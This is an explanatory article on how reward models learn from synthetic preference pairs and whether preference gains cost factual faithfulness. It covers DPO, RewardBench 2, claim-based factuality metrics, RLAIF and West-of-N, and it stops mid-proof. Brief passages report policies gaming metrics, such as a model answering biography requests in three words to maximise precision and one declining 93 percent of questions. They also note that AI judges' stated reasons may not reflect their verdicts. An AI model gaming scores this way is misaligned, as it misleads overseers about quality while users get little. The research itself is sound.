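# Preference Alignment and Factual Faithfulness in Reward Models Trained on Synthetic Preference Data

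## What are preference alignment, factual faithfulness and synthetic preference data?

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a numerical score for an answer to a prompt, instead of text. Developers use the scores to steer a chatbot or summariser towards answers that people like. The reward model learns to score from preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. In early systems, people supplied the labels. Language models now supply many of the labels and write most of the answers, and such pairs are usually called synthetic preference data.

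Preference alignment is how often a reward model ranks two answers the same way human judges did. Factual faithfulness is whether an answer contains only claims that its source supports. A summary can please readers and still contain a date that is not in the source. The training method does not guarantee that the two qualities improve together, even though people generally dislike invented facts.

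### How a preference pair trains a reward model

The standard method rests on a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its share of the two strengths added together. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, writes each strength as e raised to the item's score. The probability then depends only on the difference between the scores:

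```
P(chosen beats rejected) = e^c / (e^c + e^r) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − r))

c = score of the chosen answer, r = score of the rejected answer
```

Take a pair in which the reward model currently gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and 1 / 1.45 is about 0.69. The model in its present state therefore puts the probability of this label at 69 percent. Training minimises the log-sigmoid loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability (the sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + e^−z)):

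```
loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)
```

For this pair the loss is about 0.37. If the label were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step changes the model's parameters to widen the gap in the labelled direction, in proportion to one minus the probability, which is 0.31 here. At a gap of 3 it would be about 0.05, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly affect it. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to both scores would change nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own.

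An early example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contract labellers ranked four to nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In a test that split the labellers into groups, reward models matched the preferences of the labellers they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of held-out labellers 69.6 percent of the time. The labellers agreed with one another on 72.6 percent of comparisons, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target for a reward model.

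Three parts of the process can involve a model instead of a person:

- The label is synthetic when an AI judge, meaning a language model prompted to compare or grade answers, picks the winner.
- The answers are synthetic when models write them and people rank them, as with InstructGPT.
- Both are synthetic in UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts which, as Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, describe it, pairs answers from several models according to ratings from GPT-4.

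Some recent datasets use no judge. Lambert reports that for the open model Olmo 3, the chosen answers came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion, so the larger model's answer is always labelled as the preferred one. Since models write the answers in nearly every modern dataset, it is usually more informative to know who or what labelled the pairs.

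### From the score to the policy

The policy is the language model that the developers actually want to improve. In reinforcement learning the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual objective has a second term:

```
maximise: average score − β · KL(policy, reference)
```

The reference is normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers that resemble its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty can collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

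Best-of-N sampling has the same goal but doesn't train the policy. The policy generates N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. If four draft summaries score 0.2, 1.1, 0.9 and −0.3, the user receives the second one.

A reward model's mistakes pass into the output whether the model is used for reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. If it scores fluent summaries with an invented date above plainer, accurate ones, reinforcement learning will make the fluent, inaccurate summaries more common, and best-of-N sampling will pick one whenever the sample includes it.

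### DPO and the implicit reward

Much of the evidence on synthetic pairs comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Practitioners like it because it is simple. Lambert recommends that most of them start with it, although it performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from the objective above. For any score function r, the policy that maximises the objective has a known form:

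```
π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
```

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y on prompt x, π_ref is the same for the reference, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

```
r(x,y) = β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

Z(x) takes a great deal of computation, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and it cancels because the Bradley-Terry probability uses only the difference between their scores. This leaves the log-sigmoid loss from before, with β · log[π/π_ref] in place of the reward model's score. This quantity is the implicit reward, which is high for an answer that training has made more probable than it was under the reference.

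When β is 0.1, the gap of 0.8 in the worked example means that the policy has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of e^8, or about 3,000. This large factor is the product of small changes in probability across all the words of two long answers. The gap can also widen while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster, and Lambert notes that this often happens.

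A DPO result may not hold for explicit reward models, even though both methods use the same pairs and the same loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* and found that DPO's implicit reward fitted the training pairs about as well as an explicit reward model did. On five test settings that differed from the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percent on average and by 7 percent at worst.

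In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters. They then measured how often each reward model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
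| The same pairs with answers paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The labels for the first two rows come from GPT-4's ratings, so accuracy in those rows measures agreement with an AI judge, not with people.

Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each kind of model computes its score. An explicit reward model computes it from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which encodes much of the answer's meaning. An implicit reward model computes it from the probabilities of the specific words in the answer. In a small controlled test, they wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds to rank agreement higher. Both kinds learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models were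 right only about 2 percent of the time, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

This matters for faithfulness because a faithful summary usually rewords the source's claims. If a DPO-trained model does badly on faithfulness, the cause may be the training method rather than the preference pairs. Readers also can't discount DPO results by a fixed amount, because the implicit reward performed better on mathematics and code.

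A model's ability to rank responses can also differ from its ability to write them. DPO studies mostly report what the trained policy writes, but a reward model is judged by how it ranks responses. Razin and colleagues trained implicit reward models to tell valid round trips through a network of points from invalid ones. The models ranked 99.3 percent of new pairs correctly but could not write any valid trips themselves. Similarly, a policy that writes unfaithful summaries might still give faithful ones a higher implicit reward.

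### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is factual if it is true, regardless of what its source says. Suppose a school newsletter says, "The Moon goes round the Earth in about 27 days. Its air is as thick as ours." Someone could write three different one-line summaries of these claims.

| Summary | Faithful to the newsletter? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon takes about 27 days to circle the Earth. | Yes | Yes |
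| The Moon's air is as thick as the Earth's. | Yes | No |
| Astronauts first landed on the Moon in 1969. | No | Yes |

A model that quietly changed the second sentence to "The Moon has almost no air" would also be unfaithful, even though a reader might welcome the correction. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) study this kind of silent correction in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They argue that a summariser should report a controversial claim as written, just as a tool that extracts clinical notes should keep a patient's reported symptoms even where they conflict with medical knowledge. They accept a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer.

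Older work often puts faithfulness and factuality under one heading. Ouyang and colleagues measured both as "truthfulness". They tested faithfulness on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should add nothing to the input. InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time on these tasks, against 41 percent for GPT-3, the model it started from. They tested factuality on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and InstructGPT's answers were truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's. Both results are for a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model that learned from human labels.

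### Why an overall label can miss a factual error

In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists what a reward model has to combine into one number: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and the interface they used. The label on a pair of responses contains even less information than that number, since it only records which response was preferred.

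A judge might award one point for clear organisation and deduct 0.6 for an invented date. A well-organised summary with an invented date would then score 0.4 and a muddled but accurate one would score 0, so the judge would label the first as preferred. The label doesn't record the deduction for the date, and training a reward model on this pair raises the score of the summary with the false date.

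A reward model can still learn to penalise the wrong date if organisation and accuracy vary independently over thousands of pairs, because some pairs will then differ only in the date. It cannot learn this if the judge never spots the error, or if the polished answers are nearly always the ones with invented facts. An error that both answers share doesn't help either, because its effect on the two scores cancels in the difference.

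The instructions to the judge also matter. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the team really cared about. In that evaluation, labellers also rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked a separate box for hallucination, but the reward model learned only from the rankings.

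### Trade-off or uneven gain

The phrase "preference training neglects facts" can describe two different results. Suppose a reward model starts with 70 percent accuracy on pairs that people have ranked and 70 percent on pairs where one summary is faithful and the other is not. If training on synthetic pairs changes these scores to 80 and 66, the result is a trade-off, because accuracy on human preferences rises while accuracy on faithfulness falls. If the scores become 80 and 72, the result is an uneven gain, because both rise but by clearly different amounts. For someone who needs faithful summaries, the training is harmful in the first case and helpful in the second, though less than they might have hoped.

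Labellers' preference for InstructGPT's answers rose, but its scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original pretraining objective back in removed much of the loss without making the answers less popular. Most versions improved in both truthfulness and preference. However, the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size, even though labellers preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger.

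Labellers preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and the rate of invented content fell from 41 to 21 percent across all sizes. It is harder to say whether the largest version improved equally on both measures, because a win rate (the share of comparisons that one system wins) can't be compared directly with an error rate.

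## How are agreement and faithfulness measured side by side?

To compare the two outcomes, researchers need at least one score for agreement with people and one for factual accuracy, both from the same system. They can test the reward model by checking how it ranks answers with known labels, or test a policy trained with it by checking what the policy writes. Testing the reward model takes fewer resources and shows the effect of the preference pairs more directly. Testing the policy gives a better picture of what users read, but a bad result could come from the pairs, the reward model or the training method.

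### Agreement with held-out human labels

The standard measure of agreement is a reward model's accuracy on human-ranked pairs that were not in its training data, where random guessing would score 50 percent. *DualEval* (2026) reports this accuracy for two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. The public model scored 57.3 percent on 195 coding pairs, 59.6 percent on 376 general pairs and 70.8 percent on 120 mathematics pairs. A proprietary model from the paper's own team scored 73.9, 74.2 and 87.5 percent on the same pairs.

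These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the highest possible score. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out the assumption behind most reward models, which is that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. Suppose 70 percent of people would choose answer A over answer B. A reward model that always ranks A higher will match a randomly chosen annotator 70 percent of the time, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen annotators will match each other less often, in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of cases, because either may hold the minority view.

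The same rate of agreement between people can therefore imply different ceilings on a reward model's accuracy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons. If opinion split in the same proportion on every pair, the split would be about 84 to 16, and the best possible reward model would score about 84 percent. If 45 percent of the pairs were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses, the labellers would agree just as often, but the ceiling would be only 72.6 percent. InstructGPT's reward models matched their own labellers 72.4 percent of the time, which is about 11 points below the ceiling in the first case and almost at it in the second, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell how close they came to the best possible score.

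Better instructions can reduce disagreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, three annotators agreed unanimously on whether an answer was correct in 61 percent of cases at first, and in 75 percent after the team improved the instructions. Some disagreement remains regardless of the instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes it to subtle differences in tone, varying expectations about how informative or safe an answer should be, and the annotators' own biases. It concludes that some preferences have no universally right label.

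The maximum achievable score is higher on pairs where one answer is objectively better. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), doctoral students gave three labels to each of 50 items from the original RewardBench, a test of reward models. The items were among those the leading models most often got wrong, yet the students' majority votes matched 98 percent of the benchmark's labels. A score of 75 percent could therefore be close to the best possible on human preferences but far below it on facts.

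Accuracy is also a poor guide to why a model ranked a pair correctly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied AI judges that write out their reasons. They split expert annotators' explanations into separate points and counted how many of them each judge also made. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rate of matching the experts' reasons was almost 50 percent lower.

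In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both judges, o3 and o3-mini, chose the same answer as the expert, but they gave different reasons. o3 cited the other answer's violation of the limit and its omission of the product's name, while o3-mini cited the chosen answer's emojis and its heading, which claimed it was under the limit. A judge's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict, and most reward models don't write any. To learn whether a reward model detects errors, researchers need pairs of answers in which they control the error.

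### Pairs that differ in a fact

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a factuality test of 475 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They made it in four steps:

1. A pool of nine language models answered the prompts, sometimes normally and sometimes under an instruction to make subtle factual errors.
2. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate.
3. The team put one accurate answer together with three inaccurate ones.
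4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer of the four, and the team threw out the groups in which it disagreed with GPT-4o, about 30 percent of them.

A reward model passes an item only if it scores the accurate answer above all three others, so random guessing would pass 25 percent of items. Pass rates aren't comparable with accuracy on ordinary pairs. A model that scored the accurate answer above each rejected answer 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass only 0.9³ ≈ 73 percent of items.

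The newest systems in Malik and colleagues' table date from mid-2025. A few of its rows show how far the factuality score can differ from the overall score, which is the average across six domains.

| System | Type | Factuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | AI judge | 87.2% | 82.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 82.7% | 76.5% |
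| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 81.3% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 67.4% | 77.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly higher average than Claude Opus 4 but scores 15 points lower on factuality. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, an undated catalogue entry covering 188 scored systems, does not list the benchmark as saturated.

Malik and colleagues also varied the source of the rejected answers. The test was hardest for reward models when every rejected answer contained a naturally occurring error, and easier when a model had been told to insert one. The appendix that reports this doesn't give the size of the difference. The team kept both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few items, and used somewhat more deliberate errors than natural ones.

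The difference matters for tests that contain only deliberate errors, such as the chat portion of RM-Bench. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes this portion as 129 prompts whose rejected answers contain injected errors. A good score there may overstate how well a reward model catches the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

The most useful evidence in *RewardBench 2* for comparing the two outcomes comes from reward models that the team trained on two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing preference datasets. The table gives the best result for each combination.

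| Base model | Training pairs | Factuality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5% | 70.5% |

In every case the Skywork pairs gave a higher average but a factuality score 8 to 13 points lower. With 475 items, chance alone would rarely produce a gap above 6 points.

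The team also measured how often the models agreed with people on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two answers. The Skywork-trained model in the second row matched the users 61.1 percent of the time. Excluding some models that the team trained badly on purpose, six models with the same base and the Tulu pairs scored between 59.5 and 63.5 percent. The two collections therefore hardly differed on human agreement, although they differed widely on factuality.

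The comparison does not show that the Tulu pairs teach facts better, because GPT-4o labelled both those pairs and the factuality test. A reward model that had learned GPT-4o's particular judgements would therefore have an advantage on the test. The collections also differ in their prompts, answers and size.

The RewardBench 2 items have no source text, so they measure factuality rather than faithfulness. A faithfulness version would attach a source to every prompt and take its labels from that source. To be a useful test, it would also need many more unfaithful answers than ordinary output contains. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges compared answers to legal questions with the retrieved text. Pairs of judges agreed about faithfulness 84.3 percent of the time on average, but 86 percent of the answers were fully supported. Judges who assigned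 that label at random 86 percent of the time would still agree on about three quarters of the answers.

### Errors planted in long answers

An error is easier to miss in a long answer than in a short one. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested this by planting errors at known places. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-4o then wrote false statements to fit the surrounding text, and the team inserted one per 1,000 tokens. Each rejected answer has a chosen counterpart with a similar but true statement in the same place, so the two texts hardly differ in length or fluency. A parallel set used harmful phrases instead of false statements, bringing the total to 7,200 pairs.

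They tested GPT-4o as an AI judge and an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. GPT-4o's accuracy was fairly high at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally fell as answers grew longer. It also missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at the beginning or end. Length affected the reward model less, but the error's position mattered a great deal, and the model did best on errors near the end.

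Huang and colleagues suggest that this comes from training. Both texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later, so a reward model may learn to give more weight to the later part. They did not test this explanation, and two systems are too few to show that reward models and AI judges generally differ in this way. Still, the result suggests that a reward model used for summarisation could do well on short pairs and then miss a false date in the opening paragraph of a long report.

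The two answers in each planted pair differ only in the planted error, so these pairs test whether a reward model detects the error, but not whether it still prefers the true answer when the false one is better written. The main part of *Long-form RewardBench* has more natural pairs, but its labels, except in mathematics, come from AI judges' ratings of overall quality.

### How a rise in agreement can hide a loss on facts

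Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pairs that people have ranked. In 150 of them the answers differ in a fact, and people prefer the correct answer. The other 850 differ in style or usefulness. Two reward models produce these results:

| | 850 other pairs | 150 pairs that differ in a fact | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 595 correct (70%) | 105 correct (70%) | 700 correct (70.0%) |
| Second model | 663 correct (78%) | 90 correct (60%) | 753 correct (75.3%) |

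From the first model to the second, agreement with human preferences rises by 5.3 points while detection of factual errors falls by 10. A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the second model. If that model's accuracy on the factual pairs fell to about 25 percent, far worse than guessing, its overall agreement would still match the first model's.

People chose the correct answer all 150 times, so human preferences aren't the cause. The factual pairs are too few to have much weight in the total. Reporting them separately is enough to reveal the loss.

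A small group of factual pairs also gives an uncertain estimate. If the two models' results came from independent samples, the 95 percent interval for the change in agreement would run from a gain of about 1 point to a gain of 9. For the factual pairs, it would run from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 1. Because only the second interval includes zero, readers might accept the improvement as real but dismiss the loss as noise. Narrowing the second interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 700 factual pairs.

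Since both models rank the same pairs, a paired comparison can give a narrower interval for the loss. It uses only the pairs that only one model ranks correctly. If the first model alone were right on 25 of the factual pairs and the second alone on 10, the interval would shrink to between about 2 and 18 points.

### Win rates for the trained policy

A good reward model doesn't guarantee a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers. However, accuracy on other tests can fail to predict best-of-N quality.

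The link was much weaker for policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method. Reward models with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that averaged about 60 on nine tasks. One that scored 72.9 produced a policy that averaged only 54.5, hardly above the 54.1 it started from. That reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the policy was initialized from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Both descend from Llama 3.1 8B but went through different post-training. Two other reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced policies that did almost as badly.

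The usual measure of preference for a policy is its win rate against a reference system. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, an AI judge picks the winners. Such judges tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval also offers a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate if both systems wrote equally long answers.

Reporting a win rate alongside a factual measure shows how preference relates to factual accuracy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reported both when they reproduced an earlier experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They used DPO to train the model on pairs it had judged itself for instruction following. The trained version won about 74 percent of comparisons with the version before DPO, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, but its factual precision score on 183 biographies fell from 53.9 to 51.6.

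This is a trade-off in the sense used here, although the loss is small and comes from one training run. The original experiment found almost the same drop, from 44.7 to 42.3, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. The biographies had no source to summarise, so the result concerns factuality.

### Checking a summary against its source

To measure the faithfulness of summaries, researchers often use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither. They give the model the source as the first text and the summary, or one sentence of it, as the second. The faithfulness score can then be the share of summary sentences that the source supports.

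In the earlier school newsletter example, an entailment model should accept the false summary about the Moon's air and reject the true one about the 1969 landing, while a fact checker with web access should do the opposite. A policy that corrected its sources would therefore score lower on faithfulness and higher on factuality.

Entailment models take little compute to run, but they make mistakes. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) compared several methods on SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgements about summaries in several languages. Raters marked whether each summary was attributable to its article. On 7,793 test examples, AI judges agreed with the raters more than a strong entailment model did, and a smaller model trained on this kind of judgement agreed with them even more.

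That specialised model was trained on data from the same collection, so its lead might not carry over to other kinds of text. Human raters agreed only 73 percent of the time, so faithfulness labels also have a ceiling well below 100 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 89 percent of the time, which Gehrmann takes as a sign that they respond to similar features of the text. If so, a second AI judge adds less independent evidence than a second person would.

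### Counting supported claims

A single verdict is too coarse for a long answer that contains thirty statements, two of them false. Claim checkers split the answer into short claims and look for evidence for each one. Amatya and colleagues describe three common versions:

- FActScore extracts "atomic facts", each with a single piece of information. Its method of extraction is specific to biographies.
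- SAFE handles other subjects. It rewrites vague claims so that they make sense on their own ("she moved there in 1911" needs a name and a place), and then removes those it considers irrelevant.
- VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could verify, and reads the neighbouring sentences while doing so, which makes the rewriting step unnecessary. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance step throws away too many verifiable claims.

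Suppose a checker extracts T claims and finds support for S of them. Precision is the share with support. On its own it rewards brevity, since an answer with one safe claim scores 100 percent. Recall at K therefore compares the number of supported claims with a target K, and F1@K combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

```
P    = S / T
R_K  = min(1, S / K)
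F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)
```

If a biography makes 25 claims, 15 of them supported, its precision is 15/25 = 0.60. With a target of 20 supported claims, its recall is 15/20 = 0.75 and its F1@20 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. A biography with only five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25 and an F1@20 of 0.40.

Real policies do exploit precision in this way. Amatya and colleagues trained one on short question-and-answer data, and it replied to requests for biographies in about three words. It had the highest precision of the six systems they compared and the lowest F1@20.

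The choice of target K can change the result. With a target of 10, the long biography in the example scores 0.75 and the short one 0.67, so most of the gap disappears. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding another system can change every system's score. Amatya and colleagues saw F1@K shift by more than 0.1 for identical answers when the median changed.

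The evidence matters even more, because it determines what S measures. S measures factuality if the checker searches the web, and faithfulness if it uses only the source that the policy had to summarise. Factuality scores also depend heavily on which evidence is used. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for systems that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. Checkers usually treat a claim without evidence as false, so a true detail that Wikipedia omits counts against the policy.

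Two members of the team labelled 300 claims by hand and found a similar bias. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84 percent of claims, a respectable rate given that the two agreed with each other on only 78 percent. However, it was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted and only 65 percent of those it rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. Claim metrics can also be too generous, because they count true statements that don't address the prompt.

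Evaluations on short factual questions also need to report the share of questions that the policy declines to answer. Amatya and colleagues tested a published model trained with KnowRL, a method that rewards declining more than answering wrongly. The model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.0 to 5.7 percent, much as its developers had reported. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10 to 93 percent, and its correct answers on the 500 questions fell from nine to two.

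### What a fair comparison needs

None of these results isolates the effect of synthetic labels. The Tulu and Skywork collections differ in almost everything, and the DPO experiment had no version with human labels. A fair experiment would start with one set of prompts and two answers to each. People and an AI judge would each label every pair, producing two training sets that differ only in their labels. Researchers would then train a reward model on each set, using the same base model and settings, and repeat the training with several random seeds to measure how much the results vary by chance.

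Using the same answers in both sets also keeps their lengths equal. The AI judge may still choose the longer answer more often than people do, and a reward model trained on its labels will learn this preference. This is an effect of the label source, so the researchers shouldn't remove it from the training data, but they should make sure the test doesn't reward it.

In the part of *Long-form RewardBench* that uses retrieved documents, the chosen answers average 995 tokens and the rejected ones 640, so a reward model that merely preferred longer answers would do well. A better test would make the correct answer shorter in half of the pairs, with results reported separately for each half.

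The test labels must come from someone other than the judge that produced the training labels. Agreement labels come from people who took no part in labelling the training data. Faithfulness labels come from people who compare each answer with its source, or from an AI judge from a different model family whose verdicts the team has checked against human ones. The unfaithful answers should contain errors that models made on their own, because errors inserted on purpose are easier to find.

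The same rules apply to any policies the experiment trains. Amatya and colleagues came close to following them when they compared five methods for improving factuality using one base model, one judge and one claim checker. Most of the published gains disappeared. Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, a small one and one that resulted from extremely short answers. Their training runs were smaller than the original ones, which may partly explain why the gains disappeared. They recommend that future comparisons report the number of claims and the share of refusals beside every score.

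A report of such an experiment should give the changes in agreement and faithfulness, each with a paired interval, and the ceiling for each measure, since the same gain in percentage points can remove different shares of the avoidable errors. If agreement rises from 70 to 75 percent and the ceiling is 84 percent, training has removed more than a third of the avoidable errors. The same rise on factual pairs, with a ceiling of 98 percent, removes less than a fifth.

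## How are synthetic pairs made, and do they bring reward models closer to human judgement?

Reward models trained only on synthetic pairs usually agree with people less often than those trained on human-labelled pairs. Adding synthetic pairs to human-labelled ones can raise agreement, by roughly one to five percentage points in the more successful experiments. Methods for making synthetic pairs differ mainly in how they decide which answer is better. Some ask a judge, while others have a model write one answer that is meant to be worse.

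### An AI judge labels two answers

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) puts a language model in the annotator's place and leaves the rest of the training process as it was. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe how a judge from Google's PaLM 2 family can label a pair of summaries:

1. The judge reads the instructions, the original post and both summaries. It then explains which summary is better, considering coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality.
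2. The researchers add this explanation to the prompt and record how probable the judge finds "1" and "2" as the name of the better summary.
3. They swap the order of the summaries, repeat the procedure and average the two results, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

This gives a soft label, which is a probability instead of a single winner. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other. The label is then 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the reward model's loss is

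```
loss = −0.6 · log p − 0.4 · log(1 − p)

p = the reward model's probability that A beats B
```

The loss is lowest when p is also 0.6, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With an ordinary label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. Soft labels therefore penalize large score gaps on pairs that the judge rated as close.

Lee and colleagues' main experiment isolates the effect of the label source well. They trained reward models from the same small PaLM 2 model on the same pairs of answers, using either the original human labels or labels from PaLM 2 Large. They then trained a policy against each reward model with reinforcement learning, and people evaluated the policies' answers.

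| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained with AI labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split, though one policy could still have been clearer and the other more accurate.

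The judge doesn't have to be larger than the policy. When the two were the same size, people preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 68 percent of the time, only slightly less often than with the large judge. Combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

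They also tried having the small judge score the policy's answers directly during training, with no reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those made with a reward model 60 percent of the time. One possible reason is that training moves the policy's answers away from those the reward model learned to score.

### Contrasting prompts produce a good and a bad answer

Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD) creates preference pairs without a judge. It gives a language model one prompt that asks for a good answer and another that asks for a bad one, then labels the answer to the first prompt as chosen.

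Pace and colleagues built RLCD pairs for TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries. They prompted for short summaries described by opposing adjectives, such as "coherent" for the chosen answer and "incoherent" for the rejected one. Three of their ten adjective pairs concern facts: accurate and inaccurate, true and untrue, correct and erroneous. RLCD can therefore produce pairs that differ in accuracy without anyone finding an error.

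The label is right only if the model follows the prompt. The model may invent a date when asked for an accurate summary, or write a faithful summary when asked for an inaccurate one. The answers also come from prompts that users would rarely write, so the reward model may learn to spot deliberate flaws but not natural ones.

### Pairing the best and worst of N answers

West-of-N, the method that Pace and colleagues propose, takes both answers from the policy itself. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". In their main experiments it works as follows:

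1. Train a base model on existing preference pairs. It reads two answers together and estimates the probability that people would prefer one to the other.
2. Sample 64 answers to each new prompt from the policy.
3. Use a knockout tournament, with the base model as referee, to find the best and the worst of the 64.
4. If desired, discard pairs that the base model is unsure about, or whose answers the policy would rarely produce.
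5. Train a reward model on equal numbers of original and new pairs.

The method relies on large differences being easier to judge than small ones. A base model that often misjudges which of two similar summaries is better may still be able to tell the best of 64 from the worst.

Pace and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let P\* be the true probability that people prefer one answer to another, and let ε be the largest error that the base model makes in estimating this probability for any pair. As N grows without limit, the theorem guarantees that

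```
P*(best beats worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε
```

If the base model's estimates were never wrong by more than 0.05, the label would therefore be correct with a probability of at least 0.90. Most of the proof is straightforward:

```
P*(selected pair) ≥ P_base(selected pair) − ε
                  ≥ P_base(any other pair) − ε
                  ≥ P*(any other pair) − 2ε
```

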